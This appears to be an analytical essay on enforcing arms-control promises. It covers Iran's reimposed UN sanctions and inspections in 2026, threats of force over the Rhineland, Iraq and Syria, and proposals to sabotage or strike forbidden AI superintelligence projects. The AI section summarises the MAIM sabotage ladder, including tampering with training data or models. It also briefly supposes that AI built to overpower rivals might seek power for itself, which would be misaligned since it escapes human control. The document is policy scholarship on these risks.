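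Snapback had also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations of the sanctions, but only for a year. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but they were never approved. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel for another year. Eleven members again voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China voted against. Because this resolution was substantive, the Russian and Chinese votes counted as vetoes and defeated it.

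The 2015 negotiators protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the means of enforcing them. Renewing the panel and approving its members still required the cooperation of Russia and China, the two governments most opposed to the sanctions. This omission looks more serious now than in 2015, when both supported the agreement. In March 2024, Russia used its veto to end the similar panel for North Korea.

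The sanctions do have some effect. The European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days of snapback, and NDTV (2026) reports that the UN sanctions still freeze Iranian assets abroad and prohibit arms deals. But without a panel, nobody publishes an impartial count of violations. Jennifer Locetta, an American ambassador at the UN, accused Russia and China of blocking the panel to hide their own prohibited cooperation with Iran. France suggested that the Western powers might form a monitoring team outside the Council, as several governments did for North Korea, though Russia and China would be free to ignore it.

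The effect of the UN sanctions on Iran's economy is also hard to measure. Davenport had expected little effect even with good enforcement, because American sanctions already prevented most trade. In 2026 the blockade added far heavier pressure. By early December, American forces had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

### The effect on inspections and the war

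Before the sanctions returned, Davenport described a worst case in which Iran left the NPT, began work on a weapon and ended up at war again. War came five months after the sanctions returned, but Iran had not left the treaty. Israel and the United States had also attacked in June 2025, before anyone had given notice to trigger snapback, so they evidently did not need it as a reason for using force. Snapback may still have contributed to the later war, but the sequence of events is weak evidence that it did.

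The effect on inspections is clearer. Iran stopped cooperating because of the June attacks, agreed in Cairo to resume, and then suspended that agreement, citing the return of sanctions. The text of the Cairo agreement remained secret, so it is uncertain how much access Iran would have allowed. Europe understandably insisted on a firm timetable, but it did not get one, and it did not get partial access either.

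By late 2026 the war had become Iran's main reason for keeping inspectors out. Grossi said at a Council meeting on 27 October that Iran was giving inspectors access only to the Bushehr power plant (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States and the three European governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

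The agency could not say where Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent were. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a report in which the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work. Grossi had said in October that there were no signs of Iran trying to repair the bombed facilities. But a government considering another attack could cite the missing uranium, and snapback had made it somewhat harder for inspectors to find it.

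In early December Trump said that he no longer needed an agreement with Iran, and that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

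## Promises to answer a violation with force

In three cases, governments warned that a forbidden act could bring a military response: the return of German troops to the Rhineland in 1936, Iraq's resistance to disarmament between 1991 and 2003, and Syria's use of chemical weapons after 2012. No treaty or Security Council resolution had promised the later air strikes on Iran.

The German, Iraqi and Syrian cases are famous because the threat did not prevent the act. A threat that works usually leaves no crisis to study, so these cases cannot show how often threats of force deter violations. They can show where a promise broke down, because the documents reveal much about who had to decide and what worried them. They are weaker evidence about what would have worked instead. They also differ in ways that make comparison risky. The victors had imposed the original terms on Germany and Iraq, while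 Syria had not joined the treaty banning chemical weapons when it received its warning.

### The Rhineland

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, created a demilitarised zone along the French and Belgian borders. Articles 42 and 43 forbade Germany to keep fortifications or armed forces west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. France had wanted to separate the region from Germany. It settled for demilitarisation partly because Britain and the United States signed treaties promising to help France "immediately" against German aggression. But the U.S. Senate never considered the American treaty, and neither guarantee took effect, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*.

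The trigger was clear because soldiers were either in a town or not. Under Article 44 of the Treaty of Versailles, a breach "in any manner whatever" would count as a hostile act against the other signatories, but the article did not specify how they would respond.

In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy joined them in guaranteeing both the borders and the demilitarised zone. Germany had negotiated this treaty freely, unlike the Treaty of Versailles. The *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, published by the U.S. State Department, provides two routes to a response. On the slower route, the injured state complained to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. If the Council found a breach, every other signatory had to help the injured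 state immediately.

Under the faster route, which applied to a "flagrant" breach, guarantors did not have to wait for the Council. However, a guarantor was obliged to act only once it had satisfied itself that the breach was unprovoked aggression and that the assembly of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary. Each government therefore judged for itself whether it had to act at once.

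On 7 March 1936 Germany sent about 30,000 soldiers into the demilitarized Rhineland. Adolf Hitler claimed that a new French pact with the Soviet Union had already ended the Locarno treaty, and in the same message he offered non-aggression pacts and a German return to the League of Nations. His foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had advised keeping the force small so that the breach would not look flagrant.

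The League Council found Germany in breach on 19 March. Only Germany voted against, and its vote did not count. By then the four other Locarno states had not taken the faster route. The U.S. State Department notes that none of them called the German entry unprovoked aggression, and that they never settled whether troops spread among several towns had "assembled" in the zone.

This wording gave the guarantors an excuse, but it cannot be the main reason they failed to act, because the Council's finding had also completed the slower route. The British foreign secretary, Eden (1936), in *Policy Memorandum of the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, March 8, 1936*, had already advised the cabinet to accept a finding only on the understanding that France would not then attack Germany and ask for British help. He admitted that France "can always hold us to our Locarno obligations" and was relieved that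 it did not seem inclined to do so.

Eden then narrowed the promise in public. He told the House of Commons on 9 March that Britain would still help France or Belgium if either suffered an actual attack (Hansard, 1936). In effect, he had moved the trigger for British help from the demilitarised zone to the frontier, two days after Germany entered the zone. On 19 March Britain offered a further letter of guarantee, covering any measures that the powers "jointly decided upon". Eden told the House on 26 March that this added nothing to Locarno except the word "jointly", which he said was of considerable importance to Britain (Hansard, 1936). The word meant that France could not choose a response and then demand British support for it.

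Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, later claimed that a French government could have used the agreements of 19 March to force Germany out with British help. The word "jointly" makes this hard to believe.

French ministers had more reason to act than the British did, but they had no suitable plan. *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) describes a series of cabinet meetings at which civilians called for action and the generals discouraged it. The army's chief, Maurice Gamelin, could offer a partial mobilisation called the *couverture*, which would have produced about 750,000 men. The air force and navy said they could do nothing without a general mobilisation, which ministers thought would be economically disastrous. French intelligence had also overestimated German strength in the region at 265,000 troops, because it counted members of every Nazi organisation there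 as soldiers. The real number, including armed police, was about 35,000.

France could probably have won a fight. At his trial in Nuremberg, the German general Alfred Jodl said that only three battalions had gone west of the Rhine and that the French covering army "could have blown us to pieces". *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 1956) quotes this testimony and argues that a large attack by the covering army would probably have succeeded, because many German soldiers had too little training and Germany had no trained reserves. Jodl had a reason to stress German weakness, since he was denying any aggressive intent, but the numbers on the two sides support his account.

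It is less certain whether the Germans would have left without fighting. Watt says that the troops had orders to withdraw if France acted. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, a reassessment written some sixty years later, calls this a legend. It finds that the German army never received such an order, and that its commanders had wanted to reoccupy the zone since late 1933. If so, a French advance might have started a real battle, and the generals in Paris had better reasons for caution than is usually acknowledged.

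Lack of will and lack of readiness reinforced each other in France. A small force ready to move would have allowed a response at modest expense, but without one the government had to choose between a very large operation and a protest. It was a caretaker government awaiting elections, and newspapers of both left and right opposed action. The war minister, Joseph Maurin, reportedly said that mobilising would hurt morale because everyone could see that nothing would follow. Accounts of Flandin conflict. Watt writes that he urged the cabinet to act and later demanded what amounted to an ultimatum. Parker quotes Jean Zay, a junior member of the government, who recalled that a determined minister always got his way on his own subject and that Flandin had proposed nothing.

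Ready forces would have made less difference to Britain's response. France first asked for gradually increasing pressure, starting with financial and economic sanctions, and Britain refused even though these needed no army. British ministers wanted a general settlement with Germany, and much of the public saw little wrong with German soldiers in Germany. The politician Lord Lothian told Flandin that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden".

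Hitler judged the threat correctly, though without much confidence. On 5 March he lost his nerve and discussed calling off the operation, but the next day he told his cabinet that he expected only protests on paper. About a week after the entry, German attachés in London reported that the chances of war and peace were roughly even. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, wanted to pull back the garrisons nearest the border, but Hitler ignored him. A French mobilisation then might have changed his mind, though nobody can know, and stopping him in the Rhineland would not necessarily have prevented a later war.

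Germany kept its troops in the Rhineland and gave nothing in return. The League of Nations Council postponed a draft resolution on remedies at every session until 1939, when it stopped meeting. In 1937 France and Britain released Belgium from its obligations to them under Locarno, and in May 1940 Germany invaded both Belgium and France.

### Iraq's disarmament

The Security Council set the terms for disarming Iraq in Resolution 687 of April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and all work on nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), and the IAEA would inspect and supervise the destruction. Roberts argues that existing arms-control treaties were essential to creating the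 will to impose such harsh conditions.

A hidden missile was clearly a violation, but an incomplete document or a delayed inspection was harder to judge. Inspectors also needed Iraq to prove that its earlier weapons no longer existed, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991 without keeping good records.

Resolution 687 named no military penalty. The threat of force came from Resolution 678, which in November 1990 had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. The United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire had only suspended this authorisation and that a serious Iraqi violation revived it, so each coalition government could decide to use force. Russia, China and France came to insist that only the Council could decide this. The wording of the resolutions does not settle the matter. The UN Secretary-General,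 Boutros Boutros-Ghali, sided with the Americans in January 1993, when the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq after it had obstructed inspectors' flights and defied other ceasefire terms.

Iraq tested the threat again on 31 October 1998, when it stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. President Clinton sent bombers two weeks later but recalled them in mid-flight when Iraq agreed to resume cooperation. In December the head of UNSCOM, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and American and British forces bombed the country for four nights. The Council had not voted on the attack, which Russia and China condemned.

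American commanders estimated that the bombing set Iraq's missile programme back by a year or two. But the inspectors had left just before it began, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years. The enforcing states had responded quickly, but they lost their best source of information about the weapons they were trying to eliminate. After 1998 they had to rely much more on defectors, satellite pictures and assumptions drawn from Iraq's past behaviour.

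President George W. Bush renewed the threat at the United Nations in September 2002, and four days later Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. In November the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. False declarations combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. Inspectors would report any Iraqi interference to the Council, which would then meet to "consider the situation". The resolution also cited the Council's repeated warnings to Iraq of "serious consequences".

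The American ambassador told the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". He added that it did not prevent any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. France, Russia and China took the first statement as a promise that the Council would decide whether to use force. Washington relied on the second, noting that the text required the Council to meet but not to vote. The vague wording made a unanimous vote possible in November by postponing the disagreement until March.

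The inspectors' reports did not settle the dispute either. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, said in January 2003 that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By early March he was reporting better cooperation, and Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He expected the remaining work to take months. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a new resolution but withdrew it after France threatened a veto and they failed to win enough votes. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country, and the invasion began on 20 March, Iraqi time.

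Whether the 2003 Iraq war was lawful remains disputed, but the argument that Iraq's violations revived the Security Council's earlier authorization of force was weak after the United States had assured the Council that Resolution 1441 did not authorize force automatically. Britain's attorney general advised on 7 March 2003 that a new resolution was the safest legal course, though he thought a reasonable case existed without one. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal in 2004.

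The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported later that year that it had found no militarily significant stockpiles of forbidden weapons and no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Troops did find several thousand chemical shells from before 1991, mostly corroded. The group also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended. The war killed nearly 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

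Saddam cooperated only late and incompletely, even though the army gathering on Iraq's border should have given him every reason to prove his innocence. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States and had not wanted to show Iran how weak Iraq was. Suppose that keeping Iran uncertain was worth 3 units to him and avoiding an invasion was worth 100. Full openness would then have been better for him if it reduced the chance of invasion by more than 3 percentage points. If he reasoned this way, he must have thought either that invasion was very unlikely or that openness would do almost nothing to prevent it.

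Saddam Hussein told his interrogator that in 2003 he had expected another few days of bombing, as in 1998. Both sides had known that the 1998 response was limited, which led him to expect another limited one. Captured records also suggest that he counted on France and Russia to restrain Washington.

Saddam's recorded remarks about sanctions show that he also doubted openness would be rewarded. That doubt weakened any threat meant to secure openness. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, was to end once the Council agreed that disarmament was complete. But in 1997 Clinton said the sanctions would stay "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam] lasts". The following year Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy.

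Saddam's fear of Iran may not explain as much as he claimed, since a captured dictator has reasons to make his choices look strategic. Iraqi officials had lied so often and kept such poor records that they would have struggled to prove the truth even if Saddam had ordered full disclosure.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Asked about Syria's chemical weapons at a press conference on 20 August 2012, President Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and would change his calculations. Syria was then in a civil war and held one of the world's largest chemical arsenals. It had agreed to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war, but had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans making and keeping them. Obama was therefore setting his own limit rather than enforcing the convention.

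The first attacks were small, and the trigger was vague about whether small attacks counted. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising military aid to the rebels. On 21 August rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead. Britain and France could confirm only a few hundred at first, but even the lowest count was far too high for the attack to be considered small.

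Obama decided on air strikes but did not order them at once. The British Parliament voted on 29 August against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval, although he said he did not need it. Congress looked likely to refuse. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not do so. Russia took up the idea the same day, and Syria accepted it.

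The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan on 14 September 2013, the day Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria promised to apply the convention even before it became binding on the country on 14 October. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of the declared material due for removal left the country in June 2014, and an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

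Critics regard American policy toward Syria in 2013 as the classic case of a failed threat. President Obama had set a limit, Syria crossed it, and the promised strikes never came. Assad stayed in power and used chemical weapons again, and other governments may have learned to doubt American warnings. Obama's defenders point out that the threat of strikes led to the removal of far more chemical weapons than the strikes could have destroyed. American commanders had not planned to bomb the weapons stores, because that could have spread poison over nearby towns.

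Each side is largely right about a different threat. The 2012 warning was meant to deter the use of chemical weapons, and it failed at Ghouta. The threat of September 2013 was meant to compel Syria to act, and within a week of Kerry's remark Syria joined a treaty it had refused for two decades. The timing is strong evidence that fear of an attack mattered, even though Congress was reluctant. Suppose that surrendering the declared stockpile would have hurt Assad a fifth as much as American strikes. Any chance of strikes above one in five would then have been enough to make him give it up. He had even less to lose if he intended to keep some of his weapons hidden, and Russian pressure must also have helped.

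Kerry's offer also gave Assad the assurance that Saddam had lacked. If he handed over the weapons, the United States would call off the attack and leave him in power. This helped secure the agreement, but it also spared Assad any punishment for Ghouta.

On 27 September 2013, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118 to hold Syria to its agreement to give up its chemical weapons. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Council would "impose measures" under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows both sanctions and force. The resolution named no specific measure and required a new vote to adopt one, so any permanent member could veto it.

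| Attack | Chemical | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attacks, 2014–15 | Chlorine | Varied, usually few | Draft UN sanctions, vetoed in February 2017 |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin | About 90 | 59 American missiles fired at one air base |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | None confirmed | No military response |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 | 105 American, British and French missiles fired at three sites |

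Chlorine has many civilian uses, so Syria did not have to declare or surrender its supplies, but using it as a weapon breaks the convention. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions against people and companies involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. Nine Council members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, and Bolivia also voted against it. Russia, which had helped write the promise and was by then fighting on Assad's side, said the evidence was inadequate. That November it also vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation, which had just blamed the government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun.

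President Trump ordered the strike of April 2017 less than three days after that attack, without asking Congress or the Council. He had not announced a trigger of his own, and in 2013 he had publicly urged Obama not to attack. Syria could withstand the strike, and aircraft were flying from the damaged base again within a day or so. OPCW investigators later found that the government used chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018 and at Douma that April.

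The heavier strikes of April 2018 hit a research centre near Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. Reports of chlorine attacks then became much rarer, though the United States accused Syria of another in May 2019. The strikes may have caused this decline, but by the end of 2018 the government had also recaptured most of the besieged towns where it had used chlorine, so it had less use for the weapon. Investigators have not confirmed any Syrian sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun, which makes it somewhat more likely that the strikes discouraged the use of sarin, the deadlier chemical.

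Syria never declared its entire chemical weapons programme. OPCW inspectors found gaps in its declaration from 2014 onward, and the government's repeated amendments did not close them. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme.

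## Proposals to sabotage or attack forbidden AI projects

A violation can be worth so much that no later penalty outweighs it. In the earlier model, a penalty of 15 units deterred a violation worth 10 if the combined chance of detection and response was above 0.4. Some writers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would let the first state to control it dominate all the others. If that raises the gain to 100 while the penalty stays at 15, the combined chance must exceed 0.87, which is impossible if inspectors detect only 60 percent of violations. Even if every detected violation drew a response, the penalty would have to rise to about 67.

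Other states might also be unable to impose any penalty once the project had succeeded. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a state that strikes first has a probability π of destroying its enemy's arsenal. It gains V if it succeeds, loses D if it fails, and loses I either way. Striking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, V must exceed 9,100 if π is 0.1, but only about 122 if π is 0.9. Nuclear deterrence works because π is low. The paper assumes that a state in control of human-level AI would not have to fear retaliation, so its rivals gain no safety by waiting.

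*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government that assumes superintelligence would defeat its nuclear forces has to stop a forbidden project before it is finished.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state, a project to build it costs 20, and rivals stop the project in time with probability q. The project's expected value to the state is then 100(1 − q) − 20, so the threat of being stopped deters the state only if q is above 0.8. If q is 0.7, the state goes ahead, but rivals still have a 70% chance of stopping it from getting superintelligence. Prevention can therefore protect other states even when the threat of it fails to deter.

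### Sabotage without a treaty

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that the leading AI powers already deter one another, in a relationship they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They describe five steps:

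1. Espionage, for instance by breaking into developers' phones and workplace messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model so that it turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

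Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make these steps known in advance, develop better cyberweapons for the purpose, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also favour an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences, that nobody will fortify data centres.

The threat is supposed to be credible because ignoring a rival's project would be so dangerous. The government in the earlier example needed a binding promise because responding would lose it 8 units and inaction only 6. If letting the project finish would lose it 60, it would respond without a promise. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, which they say nobody could verify, and write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

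MAIM involves no treaty, so a state that defies it violates no agreement. It is also not yet a pre-committed response. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the response in detail but do not specify what would trigger it, and a government that held back would break no promise. Their case rests on a prediction of how frightened governments will behave. Governments could turn that prediction into a commitment by declaring what they would do and what would trigger it.

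Covert sabotage fits awkwardly in such a declaration. It can delay a project, but it deters the next one only if the target suspects sabotage. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker, but a developer who blames a software fault learns nothing about a rival's resolve.

### A treaty that permits attack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would later join.

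Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. The draft enforces this mainly by limiting the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Members may train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ they may not train at all. The ceiling for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is 10²³.

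These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, according to Scher and colleagues. The draft would let people keep using such models but stop developers from training new ones on that scale. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

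Article XII of the draft covers "protective actions". According to MIRI's *Summary*, a member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is attempting to develop superintelligence. The published wording also covers actors that are about to start and states that never joined. Members should begin with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may use cyber or military attacks only when these measures have failed or in an emergency. An attacker must limit harm to bystanders, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stops. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind.

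The article permits a response but does not require one, so a government that did nothing would still comply with the treaty. Each member decides for itself whether to attack, and an executive council reviews the decision afterwards. The council acts by consensus and would at first consist of the United States and China. If one attacked the other, both would have to agree on whether the attack was justified.

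Attacks on states that have not joined the treaty would be hard to justify legally. A treaty cannot take away the rights of non-members, and the UN Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Article XII cites self-defence, but many governments would reject that argument for an attack on a computing centre that had not yet harmed anyone.

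### Seeing a project in time

Rivals can stop a project only if they notice it before it succeeds. A project using present methods would need enormous data centres, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state could hardly hide the buildings, their electricity use or the researchers. But satellites cannot show how capable a model inside one of those buildings will be. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that nobody knows a system's abilities before training it, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, concludes that governments should act early, but a government that attacked early would be acting on weaker evidence.

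Scher and colleagues discuss a related objection to their draft. Because the draft leaves existing chips in use, a state could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A state with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. That is less than the five days the draft gives a member just to answer an inquiry about its conduct.

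But passing the limit would not produce superintelligence. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, and none was superintelligent. If training a superintelligence took 10²⁷ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same chips would need about eight years to do it, and 100,000 chips would need about ten months. The low limit therefore gives other states time to react.

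Better training methods would shorten that time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, the ten months would shrink to one month after about two years, and at the higher rate after about seven months. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give perhaps a decade of warning, but it would also end most present uses of AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to rely on strong inspection and the will to enforce the treaty.

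### What an attack could destroy

A state could try to protect its project by building its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction. This is a persuasive argument against relying on a single fortified site, but a state could also spread its computing over many small sites.

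*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any one large data centre, and may eventually make large data centres unnecessary. The draft treaty addresses this better than MAIM because it would bring even quite small groups of chips under inspection. However, collecting the chips in a few known places would make them easier to attack, so a state might reasonably be wary of joining.

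An attack becomes much less useful once training has finished. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models are about one terabyte in size, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. After the 2025 attacks on Iran, inspectors could not account for its enriched uranium, and surviving copies of a model would be even harder to find.

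The early steps of MAIM, sabotage and hacking, may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to guard important projects closely and use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software. They add that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If the early steps fail, the only threat left is a missile strike, which Hendrycks and his co-authors regard as a last resort that nobody should need. That would be far more dangerous than the arrangement they recommend.

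### The trigger and the danger of misreading it

A "destabilizing" AI project triggers MAIM, but governments will differ over which projects are destabilizing. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and list the definition of thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

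The draft treaty's training limits are precise, and inspectors could check them at monitored sites. But they are as arbitrary as Iran's limit on heavy water, and by 2025 companies had openly trained models with several times as many operations as the draft allows. Article XII sensibly ties force to an attempt at superintelligence instead, but that condition is vaguer. Several American companies already say they want to build AI that surpasses people at most or all mental tasks, and a hostile government could cite those statements as credible evidence of such an attempt.

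A mistake could have terrible consequences because the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If cyberattacks no longer work, the government may consider firing missiles at the building. They stress that MAIM deters only leaders who believe in it. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry would not expect an attack, and might mistake one for the start of a war.

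Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear power would attack at all. Katzke and Futerman think it might gamble that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war, especially if it used cyber or conventional weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting. Players in a game do not risk their own cities, however, so this is weak evidence about real leaders. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, and expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

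During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy had photographs of the missiles. Evidence of rapid AI progress inside a data centre would be harder to recognise, and the first leaders to see it would have little time to convince others.

Reassuring rivals might reduce the risk of such attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the concern that rivals may be tempted into a preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain powerful AI first. It examines how Washington could show that it would not abuse that advantage, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Rivals would need some way to check those rules, because a government could change them once it had the advantage.

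Despite these objections, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. An unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race would increase it more. They are also undecided about how deterrence would affect the AI systems themselves. Governments in a long standoff might build AI to police and overpower their rivals, which could make the AI more likely to seek power for itself, but the standoff would also give researchers more time to learn how to control it.

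### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman answer that such enforcement would be largely unnecessary. They argue that a state that raced to build superintelligence would risk a great-power war, the loss of control over the superintelligence and the collapse of its own political system. If governments understood this, they would prefer to hold back as long as they had some confidence that others would too.

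Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 units if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it believes the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine, so even poor inspection would give enough assurance.

The conclusion depends on racing alone having a low value. If it were worth 9 units, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which builds on this argument, adds that the two states may face different incentives. The one in front has room to pause, while the one behind may be tempted to neglect safety to catch up.

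In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables, a state gets 3 units if it races alone or if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. The state would then do better to race if it had even the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back. A threat of sabotage could change this by making a state that races alone less likely to succeed.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose a state values controlled superintelligence at 100 units and losing control of it at −1,000. If it puts the chance of losing control above about 9 percent, it will hold back from building superintelligence even without a threat. A government with the same values that puts the chance at 2 percent expects to gain 78 units, so it goes ahead. The threat of force therefore matters mainly for governments that think losing control is unlikely.

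Even a government that sees the danger may race if it distrusts the others. Katzke and Futerman expect that the United States would build superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States did not. They also count the prospect of war among the reasons to hold back, so their argument still relies partly on the threat of force. Under their argument, a formal promise to use force is less necessary, provided that everyone already expects a dangerous reaction.

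### Whether leaders would carry out the threat

Barnett concedes that leaders might not commit to military action, which would leave the threat too weak to deter. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because restraint at home would be expensive and would show that the leaders took the danger seriously.

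But an attack could itself start a nuclear war. Suppose a government would lose 60 units if a rival finished its project and 1,000 units in a nuclear war. An attack that was certain to stop the project would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing a nuclear war was below 6 percent. If the government thought the project had only a one-in-ten chance of producing superintelligence, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent. Doubtful evidence can therefore keep even leaders who sincerely fear superintelligence from attacking.

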